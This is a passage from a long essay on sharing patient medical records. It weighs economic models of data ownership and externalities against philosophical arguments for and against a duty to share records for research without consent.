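Jones and Tonetti's 2020 article reaches the same conclusion as the working paper. Its appendix contains the same formula for the best share, which gives 56% with the 2019 values. A summary by the American Economic Association (2020) reports that firms sell competitors 25% of what consumers would choose to sell, which is close to the working paper's ratio of 13% to 49%, or about 27%.

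The most dramatic figure, the loss of 60% of welfare under a ban, should carry the least weight in a debate about patient records because it depends on sharing among a very large number of firms. The example has about 100,000 firms, and under the best arrangement each learns from 56% of the data of all the others. A ban cuts the data available to each firm to about one part in 57,000. Output rises only weakly with data, in proportion to its 0.064th power, but 57,000 to the power of 0.064 is about 2, so the ban halves consumption. Slower growth accounts for most of the remaining loss. If each firm could learn from only ten others, which is closer to the situation of ten hospitals pooling their scans, the gain from sharing would be about 12% by the same formula.

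Jones and Tonetti write that the example "should not be viewed as a formal calibration". It assumes that all firms benefit equally from data and that every firm's data is equally useful, and they describe their treatment of privacy as ad hoc. They tried a wide range of values for the importance of data, firms' fear of creative destruction and people's dislike of sharing. Consumer ownership usually left people better off than firm ownership, and at worst it left them 0.7% worse off. Firm ownership did slightly better only when selling data hardly threatened firms and people cared a great deal about privacy.

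The comparison also depends on Jones and Tonetti's assumption that consumers cannot promise to sell their data to only one firm. If they could, and everyone could bargain freely, who owned the data at the start might not matter. The assumption seems reasonable for medical records, since a hospital would have trouble finding out whether a former patient had sold her scan elsewhere.

The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Is data nonrivalrous* objects that data is often of little use outside the firm that collected it. It cites interviews in which engineers and executives considered how they would use exported Facebook data to compete with Facebook. The interviewers concluded that the data was too tailored to Facebook to be much use for anything else. When Caesars Entertainment went bankrupt, assessors valued its customer loyalty programme at nearly $1 billion, but an official report predicted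 that it would be hard to sell because another company would struggle to absorb it. The Center goes too far in claiming that the model breaks down if firms cannot learn from one another, because this is what happens in the model under a ban on sales, and the equations still have a solution. But the objection does cast doubt on the size of the gains.

It probably applies less to patient records than to Facebook profiles. A given level of creatinine, the waste product that doctors measure to check the kidneys, means much the same in Leeds as in Boston. Doctors' notes and billing codes vary more from place to place, and a hospital that buys them may have to spend a lot to make them comparable with its own.

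Some evidence suggests that giving patients control can encourage them to produce medical data in the first place. Jones and Tonetti cite Miller and Tucker's finding that genetic testing spread more when privacy rules let patients control whether others could pass on their results. Rules that required only informed consent did not have this effect. The finding supports giving patients a say over later uses of their data, but it does not show that they would sell their records widely or that a market in records would work well.

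### What one twin's record reveals about the other

Sharing one person's genetic data can also reduce a relative's privacy. Identical twins, for example, have almost exactly the same genes, so one twin's data reveals the other's genes. Jones and Tonetti's model leaves this out by assuming that the loss of privacy falls only on the person the data describes.

Suppose two identical twins would each pay £100 to keep their inherited risk of a disease secret, and a data company would pay £60 to learn each twin's risk. Secrecy is worth £200 to the twins together and the information is worth £120 to the company, so the company ought not to learn it. But the company needs only one twin's record to learn about both. If it offers one twin £105 and she accepts, the company gains £15, she gains £5, and her sister, who had no say, loses £100.

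The price could fall to £1 if each twin expects the other to sell, because neither would then have a secret left to protect. An economist who saw that price might conclude that the twins hardly care about privacy, even though each would have paid £100 to keep the secret.

Jones and Tonetti cite an experiment with a similar flaw. Most students surveyed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology agreed to give away the email addresses of three close friends for a free pizza. Jones and Tonetti take this as a sign that people will give up privacy for a small reward, although their own example assumes a much larger privacy cost. But the students were giving away their friends' addresses, so the experiment is better evidence that people undervalue other people's privacy than that they undervalue their own.

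The effect extends beyond families. The Living Library's *The Economics of Social Data* describes how data about one person carries information about others who resemble her. According to *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data* (Sun, 2026), Acemoglu and co-authors showed in 2022 that online platforms can acquire too much data because each user ignores what her data reveals about everyone else. Ignoring this harm to others leads users to share too much, whereas the million patients shared too little because the effect they ignored was a benefit.

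### Good news and bad news about a sister

Information that a medical record reveals about a patient's relative can help the relative as well as harm her. Suppose 1 person in 400 carries a gene variant, inherited from one parent, that greatly increases the risk of a cancer. If a woman's record shows that she carries it, her sister's chance of carrying it rises from 1 in 400 to about 1 in 2. If the record shows that she does not, her sister's chance falls to about 1 in 800. A doctor who learned that the woman carries the variant could offer her sister screening, but a life insurer with the same information could raise the sister's premium or refuse to cover her.

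In Sun's own model, one person's disclosure can harm or benefit another. A seller such as an insurer does not know whether a customer values a policy at 3 or at 1, and has to quote one price. If it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that she values it at 3, it earns more on average by charging 3. Otherwise it charges 1. Suppose it puts the chance at 30% and charges her 1. It then buys data about a similar customer, which raises its estimate to 40%, so it raises her price to 3, even if she has never dealt with the firm that sold the data. If the data had instead lowered the estimate from 40% to 30%, her price would have dropped from 3 to 1.

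In this model, the customers who lose most are those whom the new data barely pushes over the threshold. Sun also finds that the effect disappears under perfect competition, because sellers can no longer charge each customer what they think she would pay. That finding does not apply to the sister's life insurance. In Sun's model, serving a customer costs the seller nothing, whereas an insurer's costs depend on how likely the customer is to fall ill or die. Competition between insurers pushes the sister's premium towards her estimated risk, so news about her sister would affect it even in a perfectly competitive market. A law forbidding insurers from using genetic results would protect her better than competition would.

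Sun favors letting each customer decide whether a seller may use other people's records to set her price. In the model, this does better than both a free market in data and a ban, because customers allow the uses that help them and block the ones that hurt them. This form of consent is unusual because the person who gives it is not the person whose record is used. It would suit genetic relatives well, but an insurer might guess why a woman had blocked the use of her sister's test, so the right would be of little use unless the law also stopped insurers from penalizing her for refusing.

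### When the harm to others outweighs the benefit

Both the benefit and the harm arise because people are similar to one another. Researchers can learn from one woman's kidneys how a drug will affect other people's, because kidneys are much alike. An insurer can also learn about her sister, because the two have similar genes. Suppose that sharing a patient's record is worth b to other people, does them harm worth h, and costs the patient c, and that she receives a payment p. If we ignore her own tiny part of the benefit, a selfish patient shares if p is at least c. Sharing is worthwhile for everyone taken together if b − h is at least c. Patients will therefore tend to share too little if p is less than b − h, and too much if p is greater.

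Among the million patients, b was £50 and both h and p were zero, so too little sharing was inevitable. If each shared record also costs three relatives £20 each, the harm to others is £60, which is more than b, so nobody should share, not even a patient who does not mind at all. The £10 payment, which was the best policy at the original level of privacy risk, now produces a loss of £18 million instead of a gain of £36 million.

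Nobody in this debate has measured b and h for a typical patient record. The models of Conti and colleagues and of Sun are theoretical, and Jones and Tonetti assumed a privacy cost instead of estimating one. Still, the size of h depends mainly on who can use the data and what they are allowed to do with it. In a system like OpenSAFELY, researchers see only tables and graphs, so they cannot look up anyone's relatives, but they can still discover that a drug damages kidneys. For research of this kind, too little sharing is the more likely problem. If a laboratory sells genetic results to a company that can link them to families, h may well exceed b, particularly if the company does not share what it learns.

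Sharing medical data can harm patients even when nobody can identify a single record. If researchers find from pooled data that people with a certain diagnosis die younger than insurers thought, life insurers can charge more to everyone who has it, including patients who refused to share. A patient cannot protect herself by withholding her own record, because researchers will reach the same result without it. A limit on how insurers may use the finding would protect her.

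## The argument that patients have a duty to share

Economists see too little sharing as a problem of incentives, which payments or sharing by default might solve. Several philosophers go further and argue that patients who refuse to share usually do something wrong. They first made this argument about volunteering for clinical trials and later applied it to medical records.

### Three grounds for a duty

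In 2005 the philosopher John Harris argued that people have a moral duty to take part in medical research. He gave two grounds, rescue and fairness, and Chan and Harris (2008), in *Free Riders and Pious Sons*, defended both against critics. Applied to a patient record, the argument from rescue has three premises:

1. A person who can prevent serious harm to others at a reasonable cost to herself ought to do so.
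2. Research on patient records prevents serious harm.
3. Sharing a record costs the patient little.

If all three are true, she ought to share her record. The argument from fairness starts from what she has already received:

1. Anyone who accepts the benefits of a shared practice ought to do a fair share to keep it going.
2. Almost every patient accepts treatments that exist because earlier patients took part in research.
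3. Money alone cannot keep research going, because it also needs patients or their data.

On this argument, paying taxes does not fulfil the duty to share. Chan and Harris compare someone who contributes only through taxes to a passenger who pays 50p towards a £10 ride, and who may still be treating the other passengers unfairly.

Schaefer, Emanuel and Wertheimer (2009), in *The Obligation to Participate in Biomedical Research*, reject both arguments. They think the first is too demanding, since it would also oblige people to give away much of their wealth, and even to join a risky trial if society stood to gain enough. They answer the second with the example of a street whose residents have to pay for a speed hump themselves. A resident who pays his share reduces what his neighbours owe, but a patient who joins a trial doesn't reduce the burden on the people who made her own treatment possible,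 because they have already borne it.

They offer a third argument instead:

1. Medical knowledge is a public good from which everyone benefits.
2. People ought to do their part for an important public good that benefits them, unless they have a good reason not to.
3. Research cannot produce medical knowledge without participants.

They compare this duty to that of a driver whose catalytic converter has worn out. He ought to replace it because doing so helps keep the air clean for everyone, even though it saves other drivers no money. This argument differs less from the fairness argument than it seems to, because Chan and Harris also hold that a patient owes support to the practice of research, not repayment to particular people.

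The duty that Schaefer and colleagues defend has limits. A sincere religious objection or an excessive burden can override it, and nobody has to join every study. They compare it with an academic's duty to do peer review, which requires a fair share of the work but allows some refusals. They want people to take part unless they have a good reason not to, and they want public opinion, not the law, to bring this about.

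Schaefer and colleagues' main example is John, a man with a chronic illness who would have to accept a randomly chosen treatment, extra blood tests and MRI scans to join a trial. Sharing a record requires none of this, so the burden is much lower, but the need is also less obvious. They cite an estimate that if the share of cancer patients joining trials rose from 5% to 10%, a typical study would take about one year instead of four. There is no comparable shortage where researchers can already query tens of millions of records by default.

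### Easy rescue and minimal risk

Porsdam Mann and colleagues apply the argument from rescue to records directly. They begin with the philosopher Peter Singer's example of someone who walks past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. He ought to wade in, even though he will get his clothes muddy. They generalise this into two duties:

- Individual: if an action costs X little and benefits Y greatly, X ought to do it.
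- Collective: if Y would benefit greatly from X₁, X₂ … Xₙ all doing something that costs each of them little, each of them ought to do it.

To illustrate the collective duty, they imagine a health service that posts everyone a vial for giving a few millilitres of blood. If these small donations together ended a blood shortage, each person ought to give one. Similarly, in a study of the side effects of statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs, everyone who takes the drug supplies some data, and patients in other countries benefit as well.

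The child in the pond will certainly benefit from the rescue, whereas a study may find nothing. Porsdam Mann and colleagues accept that patients are obliged to do less when the benefit is less likely. They point out that someone who signs an organ donor card cannot be sure of helping anyone either. They also accept that other moral considerations can outweigh the duty, for instance if a study would further marginalize a vulnerable group. Since sharing a record takes no effort, they treat the added risk of a privacy breach as its main drawback.

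To judge whether that risk is small enough, they use the US government's definition of minimal risk, which a study meets if its risks are no greater than those of daily life or of routine examinations. For daily life, they use driving as the comparison. Road accidents kill about 0.01% of the US population each year and injure about 0.7%, while the yearly chance of a breach at a healthcare provider is, by their very rough estimate, 0.02%, and not every breach does harm. For routine examinations, they note that clinics use the same records every day, sometimes with weaker security than researchers have. They also consider a stricter standard, under which a risk is minimal only if people would accept it for a charitable purpose. They respond that societies already impose jury service, quarantine and vaccination for the common good.

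These comparisons are weaker than they look. People accept the risks of driving because it takes them where they want to go, and the risks of medical records because clinics use the records to treat them. Research adds a further risk, which needs its own justification even if it is no larger than the others. The relevant risk is the one research adds to a record already stored on a clinic's computer. Porsdam Mann and colleagues have a better case here, because research may add very little risk if the data stay at their source and researchers send in their queries.

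### How they would approve studies

They do not propose to abolish consent for all research on records. A study would have to pass through a series of questions:

| Question | What follows |
|---|---|
| Is the study likely to have significant value for health? | If not, it stops here. |
| Can public or existing datasets answer it? | If so, researchers use those. |
| Does it need sensitive data? | If not, as with height or eye colour, it goes ahead. |
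| Would a privacy breach carry more than minimal risk? | If not, it goes ahead without consent. |
| Can security measures bring the risk down to minimal? | If so, it goes ahead without consent. |
| Can researchers practicably ask for consent? | If so, they ask. |
| Are the risks grave? | If so, it stops, except in a national or international emergency. If not, it may go ahead without consent when the benefits very significantly outweigh the likely harm. |

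The study that includes the woman's kidney test would probably go ahead at the fourth or fifth question if researchers worked in a secure environment. A study of suicide attempts might fail the fourth question but pass the fifth because of the same safeguard. As an example of a grave risk, Porsdam Mann and colleagues give research on victims of extreme harassment, whose attackers could find them if their addresses leaked.

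Local ethics committees would approve minimal-risk studies by default. A single national authority, either a new body or an existing one such as Britain's Health Research Authority, would decide the harder cases. It would also run a compensation scheme, since everyone gains from research but only a few unlucky people suffer from a breach. Claimants would have to show that a breach harmed them, but not that anyone was negligent. This is fairer than making victims bear the loss themselves, though a patient who fails to get a job may never learn that a leak was the reason.

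The last two rows of the table do not rest on a duty of easy rescue. Porsdam Mann and colleagues concede that a general duty to make moderate sacrifices to do good would have no natural stopping point. They calculate from a United Nations estimate that ending world hunger would cost each person in the developed world about $222 a year. Adding the bills for ending poverty, educating every child and limiting climate change would make the total unreasonable. They therefore think patients may reasonably refuse to take part in riskier studies. Yet they would let some of those studies go ahead without asking patients, so the permission to use the records in these cases does not come from any duty patients have.

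### Public records, used without asking

Owen Schaefer and two colleagues argued in 2009 that a duty to take part in research does not remove the need for informed consent. Similarly, if Robert has often lent Samantha his tools, she ought to lend him hers when he asks, but he may not simply take them. In 2018, however, Schaefer and Angela Ballantyne argued that researchers may sometimes use patients' records without asking, because patients have a duty to share them.

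Ballantyne and Schaefer see two reasons to treat records differently. Research on a record does not touch the patient's body or change the course of her life, so she loses much less control than she would if forced into a trial. Unlike Samantha's tools, the record also does not belong entirely to her. Ballantyne and Schaefer limit their proposal to data from public health systems. They regard this data as a public resource because the data cover most or all citizens, can answer questions that matter to the public, and are collected, classified and stored by publicly funded staff and systems.

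Ballantyne and Schaefer would let ethics committees waive consent even when asking for it would be practical. This would make little difference to the largest studies, which already qualify for waivers fairly easily because contacting millions of people is impractical. It would mainly affect small and medium-sized studies, such as one of a few thousand patients with an unusual condition. The patients who would lose the right to refuse are therefore those whom researchers could most easily ask.

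In return, researchers would face stricter conditions than they do now. Among other things, they could not restrict publication of the results, or patent or commercialise them. Ethics committees would publish the minutes of their decisions, including refusals, and the public could search a database of approved studies. Researchers who breached patients' privacy could face legal or financial penalties. Ballantyne and Schaefer prefer legislation to a quiet change in the committees' rules, because they think consent from society has to make up for the lack of individual consent.

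The ban on patents would rule out much of the work that drug companies do. Schaefer and colleagues had been less concerned about patents, arguing that they expire and that knowledge of whether a drug works is public even while one company controls production. The two positions are compatible, because a patient may have good reason to volunteer for a company's trial even if the state would be wrong to hand over her record for that trial.

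One objection to any duty based on fairness is that poor patients benefit less from research. Ballantyne and Schaefer answer that nearly everyone has gained from vaccines and clean water, and that patients who receive more care also supply more data, so contributions roughly match benefits. But patients who supply more data may also give up more privacy. Someone with a long psychiatric history, for example, supplies a great deal of data and may have much more to hide than a patient whose record contains little beyond a broken arm.

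They regard the loss of public trust as the most serious obstacle. They cite care.data, an English programme to widen research access to clinical records, which the government shelved after a public backlash. If patients avoid doctors or hide symptoms because they cannot refuse to have their records used in research, the records become less accurate and the patients get worse care. Openness might prevent this, but a philosophical argument cannot show that it would.

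### Is it a rescue, and is it easy?

Ploug (2020), in *In Defence of informed consent for health record research*, disputes nearly every step of Porsdam Mann and colleagues' argument. He first objects that the duty they describe is not a duty of rescue, because their formula requires people to confer large benefits at low cost, whereas rescue means preventing harm. A passer-by has to save a drowning child, but he has no duty to buy an inflatable unicorn for a child who is happily bathing, even if it would cost him little and delight the child.

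This criticism is fair, but the formula is easy to repair by limiting the duty to preventing serious harm, which Harris's version already mentioned. Kidney failure and heart attacks are serious harms, so the duty would still cover research on preventing them. It would no longer cover a study of how to make mildly uncomfortable treatments more pleasant.

Ploug also objects that research rescues nobody immediately. Some studies only confirm what doctors already know, others find nothing, and a good finding may take years to reach patients or lead to a drug that few can afford. He contrasts Singer's wide duty with the philosopher Patricia Greenspan's much narrower one, which applies when someone comes across an accident victim and nobody else is there to help. Greenspan regards this as a perfect duty, one that specifies exactly what a person owes and to whom. Otherwise, people have only an imperfect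 duty to help those in need, and they may choose whom to help and how. A patient deciding whether to share her record does not have a victim in front of her, so on Greenspan's view only the imperfect duty applies.

Delay alone is a poor excuse for not helping. Chan and Harris point out that releasing a poison into the water supply would be a terrible wrong even if it killed no one for two hundred years. A homeowner who knows that a child is likely to drown in his pool tomorrow has to put up a fence today. Uncertainty is also a poor general excuse. Schaefer and colleagues argue that people should judge a study by what they can expect from it beforehand, and that even a negative result is useful if researchers publish it. These arguments don't address Greenspan's other condition, that the victim must need this particular rescuer. The child in the pond needs the passer-by, whereas the kidney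 study can usually go ahead without any one patient.

Ploug thinks that people who want to prevent harm can often do more good, with greater certainty, by giving money to famine relief or donating blood, bone marrow or a kidney than by taking part in research. Iain Brassington made a similar point against Harris in *John Harris' argument for a duty to research*. The title of another response, *Participation in biomedical research is an imperfect moral duty*, states the conclusion these critics share.

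The defenders' best answer is that a patient can share her records and support other good causes too. Chan and Harris make this point about research in general, but it is much stronger for records. A person who spends a day in a trial cannot spend the same day volunteering at a hospice, but sharing a record uses up no time, money or blood that she could give to someone else. Schaefer and colleagues add that giving a fortune to charity does not excuse anyone from recycling. People need freedom to choose among good causes mainly because they cannot support all of them, and that reason hardly applies to sharing a record, which takes nothing away from other causes.

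Ploug has another reason for leaving the choice to the patient. The state may tax her and spend the money on research, he argues, because money is impersonal and could go towards anything. Her record reveals something about her and contributes directly to a particular study, so she bears more responsibility for the result, just as someone who carries explosives for terrorists is more responsible than someone who gives money to an organisation that supports them. This is a good argument for letting a patient withhold her record from research she thinks immoral, but it is less convincing as a general rule. The state already requires more than money, since jurors have to serve in person and British doctors must report the names of patients who may have certain infections. Besides, when a study uses millions of coded records, each patient's connection to its conclusion is almost as remote as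 a taxpayer's.

Ploug also denies that the rescue is easy, because research can do harm even when no record leaks. He cites a study that found that people with a body mass index between 30 and 40 cost the health system about €1,400 a year more than the average person. Findings like this may encourage others to blame overweight people for their illnesses or question their claim to treatment. The harm could be serious, but, as with findings that raise insurance premiums, one patient cannot prevent it by withholding her record. The risk of such harm is a reason to redesign or reject a study. Ploug replies that patients who foresee the harm can protest, refuse and persuade others to refuse, so that consent works rather like a vote.

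Together, these replies support the duty more strongly than Ploug acknowledges, provided that the risk really is very small. They do not settle whether a strong reason to share amounts to an obligation. *Defending the duty to research?*, a later rejoinder, argues that this question, along with others about fairness and rescue, is enough to undermine the defence of the duty.

### What one missing record changes

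The argument from a collective duty of easy rescue infers what each person must do from what everyone can achieve together. But in a study of 470,000 people, one patient's record almost never affects the outcome. If nobody would be worse off without her record, it is hard to see why she has a duty to share it.

*The moral obligation to be vaccinated* (Giubilini, Douglas and Savulescu, 2018) uses a similar case, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, to think about vaccines. Many wounded men lie thirsty in a desert, and an equal number of people each have a pint of water. These people can pour their pints into a cart, which will carry the water to the men to share equally. If there are 10,000 of each, one pint gives every man an extra 0.06 millilitres, or about a drop. None of the men would notice, but Parfit thinks it clear that each person should pour in her pint. He proposes, roughly, that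 members of a group ought to act if three things are true: their action helps people when enough of them do it, it helps most when all of them do it, and each of them knows this and expects enough others to act.

One difficulty is that a donor asked to add her pint of water to the cart for the men in the desert may be thirsty herself. If she drinks it, she gains a good deal and no man notices the loss, so the total benefit seems greater if she keeps it. Every other donor can reason the same way, which would leave the cart empty. A patient who dislikes sharing her record can use the same argument.

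Giubilini and colleagues respond by imagining that each pint goes to one particular man. A donor who kept hers would then leave him to die, and it seems odd that mixing the water first should excuse her. They admit that someone could dispute this. They have a firmer answer for vaccines, because an unvaccinated person may be the one who infects somebody else. If the chance were 0.1%, one in every thousand unvaccinated people would do so. Withholding a medical record doesn't infect anyone, and *A Moral Duty to Share Data?* (2019), which tests whether the vaccination arguments apply to sharing data with AI developers, says it is hard to believe that one person's refusal would put anyone at that kind of risk.

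A single record can still matter because it has a small chance of making a large difference. The philosopher Shelly Kagan argued in 2011 that this is true of many contributions that seem useless. If a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25 and sends for a new crate after every 25 sales, most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more birds. On average, then, each customer is responsible for one chicken. A study has a similar threshold, since one more record might be enough to lead researchers to report a harm.

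For records, this expected effect varies enormously. In the kidney example, with 235,000 people in each group, one more pair of records was expected to add at best 1/75 of a detected injury. With a million people in each group, it would add about 1/156,000. If sharing costs each patient £10, the cost per additional detected injury rises from £1,500 to about £3.1 million. Dividing the larger study's benefit equally among its participants would overstate the value of the last pair of records by a factor of about 1,250.

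Mark Budolfson, a critic of Kagan, argues that waste and spare stock in the supply chain between farms and shops can make the chance that one purchase matters far smaller than the simple average suggests. Another critic, Julia Nefsky, doubts that every such case contains a trigger. There may be no single drop of water that noticeably reduces a man's thirst, for example. Drug safety has features of cases with a trigger and cases without one. A statistical test has a sharp threshold, but regulators and companies weigh evidence more loosely, as they did with Vioxx.

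A defender of the duty can reply that one record may serve hundreds of studies, some of which will be close to a threshold. A duty to contribute to a broad pool is therefore easier to defend than a duty to contribute to any single study. A record's expected effect is largest for rare diseases, where there are few others. But patients with rare diseases are also easier to identify, and Porsdam Mann and colleagues accept that research on them may carry more than minimal risk. This means that sharing is often not an easy rescue for the patients whose refusal would hinder research the most.

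A patient with a common condition almost certainly harms nobody by refusing to share her data, and the expected harm is small. If refusing is wrong, unfairness explains why better than harm does. Giubilini and colleagues argue that the duty of easy rescue falls first on the group, which can prevent a great deal of disease with little sacrifice by its members. Fairness then requires the members to share the burden. A patient who refuses leaves others to run a risk that she avoids, while she still uses what researchers learn from their data. This can be unfair even if her own record would have made no difference.

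The fairness argument applies better to vaccines than to medical records. Stopping an infectious disease from spreading typically requires vaccinating 90 to 95% of the population, so almost everyone has to take part. The kidney study needs under 1% of the people in England, and a lottery could choose them just as fairly while exposing far fewer records. Chan and Harris themselves say that nobody has a duty to contribute more once the goal is met. The case for sharing the burden widely is much stronger for a pool used to study thousands of drugs and diseases, including rare ones, because it needs most people's records.

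However, equal contributions are not always fair. In the economic example, sharing cost most of the million patients £10 each and some £200. Chan and Harris hold that what people owe should depend on the burden to them, so a bystander who cannot swim may help in another way. Likewise, a patient who could lose a job because of her diagnosis may owe much less than her neighbour, or nothing.

### Good to share, wrong to refuse, right to take

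Participants in this debate often move from the claim that sharing is good to the claim that refusing is wrong, and then to the claim that the state may use records without asking patients, but each step needs its own argument.

Sharing medical data is usually good, as long as the benefits to other people exceed the risks. Ploug can accept this, since he thinks patients may share their records as one way of meeting their imperfect duty to help.

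Refusing to share is wrong only if the patient lacks a good enough reason. The arguments from fairness and public goods make it plausible that refusing is wrong for someone whose record contains nothing sensitive and whose health service uses secure systems for publicly useful research. But nobody else can easily tell whether a particular refusal is wrong. The patient's reason may be a diagnosis she wants to keep private, and explaining her refusal to a committee would mean disclosing it.

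Even when a patient is wrong to refuse, the state is not automatically entitled to ignore the refusal. Schaefer and colleagues observe that people ought to keep promises to their friends, yet no country enforces this. Harris thought compulsory participation in research could be justified in principle, but he preferred persuasion and did not propose compulsion as a policy.

The state may also be entitled to use information that nobody has a duty to volunteer. Doctors report patients with infectious diseases by name because of the danger to others, and this justification holds whether or not the patient would have been wrong to keep silent. Ploug overlooks this possibility when he argues that the risk of consent bias (the error that arises when people who agree to share differ from those who do not) supports compulsory inclusion only if patients already have a duty to take part. Without relying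 on such a duty, a government could argue that the research is important, that the intrusion is slight and that asking for consent would ruin the results.

To get consent waived, researchers would have to show that asking patients would ruin the results or would not be practicable. Ballantyne and Schaefer want to abolish this test because they think patients already owe their records. If patients have no such duty, a committee can still waive consent for a study of millions, but it has no good reason to do so for a few thousand patients whom a clinic could write to.

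## The argument for individual control

Defenders of individual control argue that a clinic asking a few thousand patients for their records should accept refusals. They give several reasons, and low breach rates don't rebut any of them. Some reasons concern who is entitled to decide, and would hold even if research never harmed anyone. Others concern harms that research can do even when every record stays secure.

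### Who should weigh it up

Whether to share a record depends partly on facts about security and scientific value, and partly on what the patient cares about. An ethics committee is better than most patients at judging the facts. Ploug accepts this and would keep the committees, but he argues that they cannot replace consent because they do not know each patient's values. One woman may dread her neighbours learning of her kidney trouble, while another talks openly about hers. On this view, researchers who use a record without asking are making a decision that belongs to the patient, even if she would have agreed.

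This complaint is more about freedom than privacy. In *Medical privacy and big data*, Véliz (2019) defines privacy as a state in which others have not accessed one's personal information or the private space around one's body. When OpenSAFELY runs a program on the woman's record without any researcher seeing the record, she arguably loses no privacy in this sense, but she has still had no say in what her record is used for.

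Ballantyne and Schaefer reply that losing control over data matters much less than losing control over one's body. Véliz thinks people underrate the loss because there is "nothing it feels like" to have one's data collected. She compares sharing data with joining a clinical trial, and concludes that patients who refuse to share are no worse than people who benefit from medicine without having joined a trial. One of her examples of the risk is from 2017, when criminals got hold of a cosmetic surgery clinic's files, demanded ransoms from patients and published more than 25,000 private photographs.

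Many of those patients would surely have preferred a needle in the arm. But the photographs came from a clinic's files, and they are very different from a coded kidney result in a secure research environment. Ballantyne and Schaefer are right that for most records in most research, the intrusion is milder than a physical one. That makes it easier to justify, but it still needs a justification, just as reading someone's diary does.

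### What the doctor promised

Patients tell doctors things they would tell almost nobody else, and they have little choice if they want treatment. In return they get confidentiality. Véliz describes this as a duty that comes from the relationship between doctor and patient, like the one between lawyer and client. It shelters a patient from other people's criticism of her decisions as well as from discrimination. (It also makes patients franker with their doctors, but that is an argument from consequences.) The argument from confidentiality has three steps:

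1. The patient disclosed the information in order to get care.
2. The doctor accepted it on the understanding that it was for her care.
3. Anyone who uses it for something else without asking breaks that understanding, whoever benefits.

The argument depends on its second step, and so on what the doctor promised. If he promised to use the patient's information only for her care, using it in a study breaks that promise, however secure the study is. If he promised only to keep it from people who might recognise her, research through OpenSAFELY doesn't break it. A practice can change the terms by posting a privacy notice, but the promise is worth little if the patient doesn't know it has changed.

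A patient who accepts the risks of a clinic keeping her record so that she can be treated has not agreed to its use in research, even by people who already have access to it. People who favour waiving consent sometimes answer that refusing research use protects her very little, because the record stays on the clinic's computer either way. Porsdam Mann and colleagues note that many breaches begin in primary care. This is a fair point about theft, but it does not answer the argument from confidentiality, which also concerns whether the record is used only for purposes the patient accepted.

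A doctor's duty of confidentiality may not bind a company that receives the patient's records. Véliz describes how the NHS gave patients' records to DeepMind, a Google company, for an app to detect kidney injury. Nobody informed the patients, and the Information Commissioner later ruled the arrangement unlawful. According to Véliz, DeepMind owed the patients no duty of confidentiality because it was not a healthcare professional. She proposes that such companies have the same duties as doctors and lose their licence to handle medical data if they misuse it.

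### Information that keeps to its setting

Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, defends a theory she calls contextual integrity, which helps to work out what a patient can reasonably expect. *The danger of contextual integrity*, a critique, concedes that this may now be the dominant theory of privacy among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science. Every social setting has rules, many of them unwritten, about who may share what information with whom. *Contextual integrity*, a set of lecture slides, divides a flow of information into five parts: the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, the kind of information and the terms on which it is shared. As a first approximation, a flow respects privacy if it follows the established rules of its setting.

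Bit by Bit's *Privacy* gives the example that many people would not mind a doctor sharing their medical records with another doctor, but would mind the doctor selling those records to a marketing company. The patient, the sender and the information are the same in both cases, but the recipient and the terms differ.

Nissenbaum uses "setting" to mean a part of social life, such as medicine. She rejects treating a company's business model as the setting, because a company could then make any sale of blood test results acceptable by building a business on it. Her theory therefore counts against the American trade in laboratory results, even though the records don't include names.

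Her theory only partly supports individual control, though. She describes privacy as "neither a right to secrecy or a right to control", in a line quoted in *Bit by Bit*. Under her theory, patients may have no complaint about a use they would expect, even if nobody asked them, and a signed consent form may not make a bizarre use acceptable. The theory also gives less guidance about new practices. *Context-Relative Norms Determine the Appropriate Type of Consent in Clinical Biobanks* applies it to hospital collections of tissue and data. The paper treats voluntary consent as one of the terms of that setting, but still has to work out which kind of consent is appropriate.

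It makes more sense to judge a new use of medical records by whether it serves the purposes for which people go to doctors than by whether it is customary. Finding out that a drug damages kidneys plainly serves those purposes. Following custom alone would mean forbidding every new use until people got used to it and then allowing it, however bad it was.

### Uses that a patient thinks wrong

Researchers at Arizona State University collected blood from members of the Havasupai tribe to study diabetes, using a consent form that covered any "behavioral/medical" research. The tribe was angry when it later discovered that scientists had also searched the samples for genetic causes of schizophrenia. De Vries, Tomlinson and colleagues (2016) observe in *The moral concerns of biobank donors* that the tribe would arguably have come to no harm if it had never found out; its members objected to the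 use itself.

De Vries and colleagues surveyed about 1,600 American adults to find out how common such objections are. At first, 68% were willing to give tissue and medical information to a biobank (a store of samples for research) for use in any study it allowed. The team then asked respondents whether they would still agree if researchers might use the samples in particular ways.

| Possible use | Still willing |
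|---|---|
| Safer and more effective abortion methods | 49.5% |
| Patents and profits for companies | 55.2% |
| Vaccines against biological weapons, which might involve developing such weapons | 56.5% |
| Genes linked to violence | 58.1% |
| The evolution of ethnic groups | 64.0% |
| Growing human organs in pigs | 64.2% |
| Stem cells with the donor's genetic code | 70.1% |

Seventy percent of the people who initially agreed later refused at least one of these uses. The survey may overstate the objections, because respondents first received a warning that some research might conflict with their beliefs. But patents, an ordinary part of drug development, put off about as many people as biological weapons did.

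Most countries would not let someone withhold tax because she disapproved of stem cell research. But Ploug would let her withhold her medical record because, unlike money, it is personal and ties her to a study's result. He adds that giving something personal expresses commitment to a cause more strongly than paying tax does. He draws on Greenspan's view that the state may require national service but must offer alternatives to the army.

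A patient who objects to some kinds of medical research can be compared to a pacifist who objects to military service. Her record is one among millions, so it involves her very little in the research. But a pacifist would also make almost no difference to an army of a million, and many countries still excuse him because he objects to taking part. They usually require him to do some other service instead. The comparison therefore supports letting patients rule out particular purposes, such as weapons or abortion research. It gives much weaker support to letting them withdraw from research altogether, and no reason to ask them about each new study of kidney drugs.

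### Harm without a leak

Ploug's main example of harm that better security would not prevent is a study that put the extra cost of obesity at about €1,400 a year per person. Its data came from registries, which draw partly on patient records.

The finding gives people who already look down on the obese a new stereotype, the person who costs everyone else money. Such stigma can lead to discrimination, and some of its victims come to believe the stereotype. The finding may also weaken solidarity with people who seem to have caused their own illness. In 1993 two surgeons argued in the *British Medical Journal* against offering coronary bypass operations to smokers.

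Medicalisation, in which people come to see an everyday activity as a medical matter, is subtler. Someone who reads about the costs of obesity may start to treat dinner with friends as a question of calories and risk. Ploug thinks this can cause needless worry, and that the change in what dinner means to that person may itself be a loss. The American Medical Association had recognised obesity as a disease in 2013, so the cost study can at most have reinforced an existing trend.

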